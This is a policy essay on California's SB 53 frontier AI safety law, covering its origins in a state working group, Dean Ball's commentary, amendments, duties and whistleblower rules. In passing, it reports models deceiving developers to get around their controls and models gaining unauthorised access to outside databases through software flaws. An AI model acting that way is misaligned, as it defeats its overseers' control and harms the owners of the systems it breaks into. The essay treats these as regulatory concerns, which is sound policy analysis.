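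Courts have begun to take up these questions. Rinkerman (2026) describes a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the first led by a state. The National Law Review reports a growing number of product liability cases over language models, including one against OpenAI by the family of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The family had no contract with OpenAI, so if it wins, developers may already owe damages to bystanders under existing law. Ball's proposed protection for certified developers would then take away a right that people now have.

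## How the report shaped SB 53 and what Ball thought of the law

When the draft report appeared, SB 53 covered only protections for whistleblowers at AI developers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Senator Scott Wiener said he was considering which of the working group's recommendations to add. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, he announced amendments that would make the largest AI companies publish their safety plans. He credited the working group in his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and borrowed its phrase "trust, but verify".

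Newsom had left room for such a bill when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that California must adopt safety protocols but should base them on an analysis of what AI systems can do. Congress had also just dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws from its budget bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), a weekly account of state legislation.

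### From recommendations to a bill

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its July analysis that SB 53 "seeks to implement" the working group's recommendations, and the bill's details support this. The group had asked developers to disclose how much time and access outside testers had. The July bill required this, as well as disclosure of any limits developers had placed on what testers could tell the public or officials. It also made reporting serious incidents mandatory for developers and voluntary for members of the public, as the final report had suggested.

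The July bill also followed the working group's advice on thresholds. It covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but would have let the attorney general change that definition from 2027. The attorney general would have had to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law applied to them, and whether outsiders could check. The working group had used the same tests to compare thresholds.

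The committee then amended the bill to include more of the report's ideas. The amendments required yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety plans, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. They exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue to spare start-ups. They also required developers to say whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability.

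The bill left out some of the group's recommendations. It did not require developers to disclose how they obtained their training data or how widely people used their models, and it did not include a safe harbour for outside researchers.

### Ball's verdict in August 2025

By August, Ball had left the White House for the Foundation for American Innovation. His Hyperdimensional article *What's up with the States?*, published on 21 August, reviewed SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. He expected SB 53 to become law and thought the drafters of both bills deserved applause for respecting technical reality and showing restraint.

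Both bills matched policies he had advocated, including disclosure by frontier developers and rules aimed at companies instead of models. They let each developer choose its own safety methods and then required it to follow them, an arrangement Ball called "pseudoregulatory". He also thought the United States could offer the bills to other governments as a lighter alternative to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

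Most of his objections concerned what the laws might become. Once a statute makes companies describe their procedures, a later legislature can easily start dictating them. Ball thought SB 53 already came close to this, because it listed details that companies had to cover, such as whom they would notify after an incident and how quickly. He also pointed out that a frontier developer in 2030 might build robots, and the bills could then govern robots in schools and factories, though nobody had written them with robots in mind.

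Ball had two narrower complaints. Developers would have to report any case in which a model deceived them to get around their controls, outside tests designed to provoke deception. He feared a flood of reports and suggested requiring them only for deception that posed a material risk. He also worried that audits would turn into box-checking and make safety plans less substantive over time.

Ball's complaint about audits is hard to reconcile with his April proposal, in which private certifiers would audit developers every year. One difference is that Ball's certifiers would write the standards, while an SB 53 auditor would only have checked whether a company had kept its own promises. That kind of audit gives companies a reason to make promises that are vague or easy to keep. This supports Ball's worry about the SB 53 version, but it also supports giving auditors better standards.

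Ball ended by asking whom the laws would help. He wrote that the public was not yet suffering from the catastrophes the laws addressed, and he doubted that the laws would make people feel the government had dealt with AI. But he found the risks believable and thought governments should take them seriously. He was much more alarmed by laws in Nevada and Illinois restricting the use of AI in mental health care, because he could not see how the developer of a general-purpose chatbot could comply with them.

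### What legislators cut

The bill changed considerably over the next two weeks. In a second analysis, dated 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen ways legislators had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported for the San Francisco Public Press that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The table shows the main changes.

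| Provision | Before the cuts | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Models covered | A covered developer's general-purpose models | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors working on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
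| Power to change the law's scope | Attorney general | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Of the working group's ideas, checking what companies say suffered most from the loss of the audits. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described enforcement as now more "trust" than "verify", because catching a company that broke its own safety rules would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The lower penalty is also a weaker deterrent, since a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must publish a safety framework.

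Restricting the law to models above 10^26 operations attracted less attention, but it moved SB 53 away from the company-based regulation that Ball had just praised. The July version required a developer that had trained one such model to account for its other general-purpose models too, or explain why it had left some out. This resembled the compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan had discussed. The enacted law excludes smaller models and only encourages developers to report incidents involving them.

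Officials also lost the power to correct this themselves. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but they don't change until the Legislature passes an amendment. This makes the process slower than the one the working group wanted, though an article in Lawfare describes the annual review as a feedback loop that will let the rules keep up with the technology.

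Several changes to the bill matched Ball's complaints. Legislators removed the audits and replaced the detailed list of procedures with a general duty to explain how a company identifies and responds to incidents. They also limited the clause on deception to cases that show "materially increased catastrophic risk", much as Ball had suggested. There is no evidence that he caused these changes, and trade groups were pressing for a narrower bill at the same time.

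### What the law requires

SB 53 places lighter duties on every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. With each new model, the developer must publish a short transparency report that includes the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk as a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

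Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted text for five years.

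Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. This gives officials some of the early warning that Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted for the public, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law sets no minimum for what a safety framework must achieve. A company could announce that it does almost nothing about a risk it considers unimportant. It can also drop a promise later by publishing a new framework. The law requires the company to publicly justify a material change within 30 days, which could embarrass it but doesn't give officials the power to reject the change.

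Ball considered the same freedom a strength of the law because it lets developers experiment. His argument is a convincing reason to let companies choose their methods, but not to let them do nothing. According to Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. Transformer suggested that published safety policies might still help courts in negligence cases, as Ball had said of SB 1047.

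The rules on incidents follow the working group's advice to begin with a short, tightly defined list. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But late amendments made the list very short. Developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the July version of the bill would have required them to report any unauthorised access. A report made after a stolen model has injured someone has lost most of its value to the state as an early warning.

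### The dispute over whistleblowers

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection and weakening safeguards. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a serious danger doesn't qualify.

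Removing protection for contractors also undermined third-party evaluation. The July bill had protected outside organisations and their staff who worked on a developer's catastrophic risks, so a testing firm could have gone to the attorney general if a client ignored an alarming result.

Supporters can point to gains for those who remain covered. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* says the law makes it easier for whistleblowers to report safety risks. Covered employees need only "reasonable cause" to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They don't have to show that the company broke a law or its own policy, which had been Bullock and Arnold's main concern about the draft. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates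 to anyone who makes a report.

Existing law addresses part of Winshell's criticism. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, so California's older protection for people who report lawbreaking should cover the engineer in another department who reports such a violation. The engineer would still lack protection for reporting a danger that doesn't break any rule.

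### Ball's forecast and later views

In early September, after the audits had been dropped from SB 53, Ball told Transformer he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign the bill by the end of the month. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Ball thought the bill was worth passing, especially since the federal government had no coherent AI safety policy. But he did not expect the average American to trust AI companies more because they had to disclose how they handled biological risks. Newsom, by contrast, said that the law "builds public trust" (California Governor's Office, 2025). Ball's doubt seems reasonable, because few people will read a safety framework, and Transformer noted that the public worried more about jobs and chatbots harming teenagers. Disclosure can still be useful if researchers,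 journalists and courts read the documents.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That month Ball published a gloomier essay about state legislation, Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026). He did not discuss SB 53, but he complained that legislators now called almost anything "transparency" because it sounded milder than regulation. One New York bill would have made developers list the web address of every source of their training data. He repeated his call for a federal law and wished the Trump administration luck with an executive order against state AI rules, while warning that there were limits to what a president could do alone.

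His complaint about a patchwork applies less well to frontier safety. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* found that the act closely follows California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies study that runs to June 2026, found that modest state laws reflecting industry practice had passed while stricter ones had failed. It said the government still hoped for a federal law to replace the states' rules.

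Ball joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a policy team called Strategic Futures (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). He made all of these judgements before taking the job. The job matters for anything he now writes about SB 53, because the law regulates his employer. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

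### The law in late 2026

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, the most detailed guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Ziosi (2026), writing with Scott Singer, Cuéllar and ten others, traced the law's approach to the working group and said that it had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Ball served on the report's advisory group while at the Foundation for American Innovation, but he was not an author, so its conclusions are not necessarily his.

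Ziosi and her co-authors say that once-hypothetical risks are now documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. This weakens Ball's August 2025 objection that the law concentrated on dangers the public was not yet facing, at least for cyberattacks. These incidents also show how narrow the reporting rules are. If a model breaks into a database and nobody is hurt, its developer may not have to report it unless the model also deceived the developer or the harm was catastrophic. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen independent evaluation.

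The first official figures are due on 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. A low number of incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that models were safe, the definition of an incident was too narrow or companies had failed to report them.

California has returned to auditing. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) noted in September that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits. The governor's office says they set the country's first standards for third-party audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Common standards could ease the shortage of qualified auditors that had led the Assembly committee to wait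 until 2030. They could also reduce the box-checking Ball feared, if they make auditors judge whether safety measures work in addition to whether a company has followed its paperwork.

State Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since proposed going further than SB 53, with a bill that would set "speed limits" to slow the development of AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Ball had warned in August 2025 that disclosure laws would make stricter laws easier to pass, although he expected legislators to impose them by tightening SB 53's own requirements.
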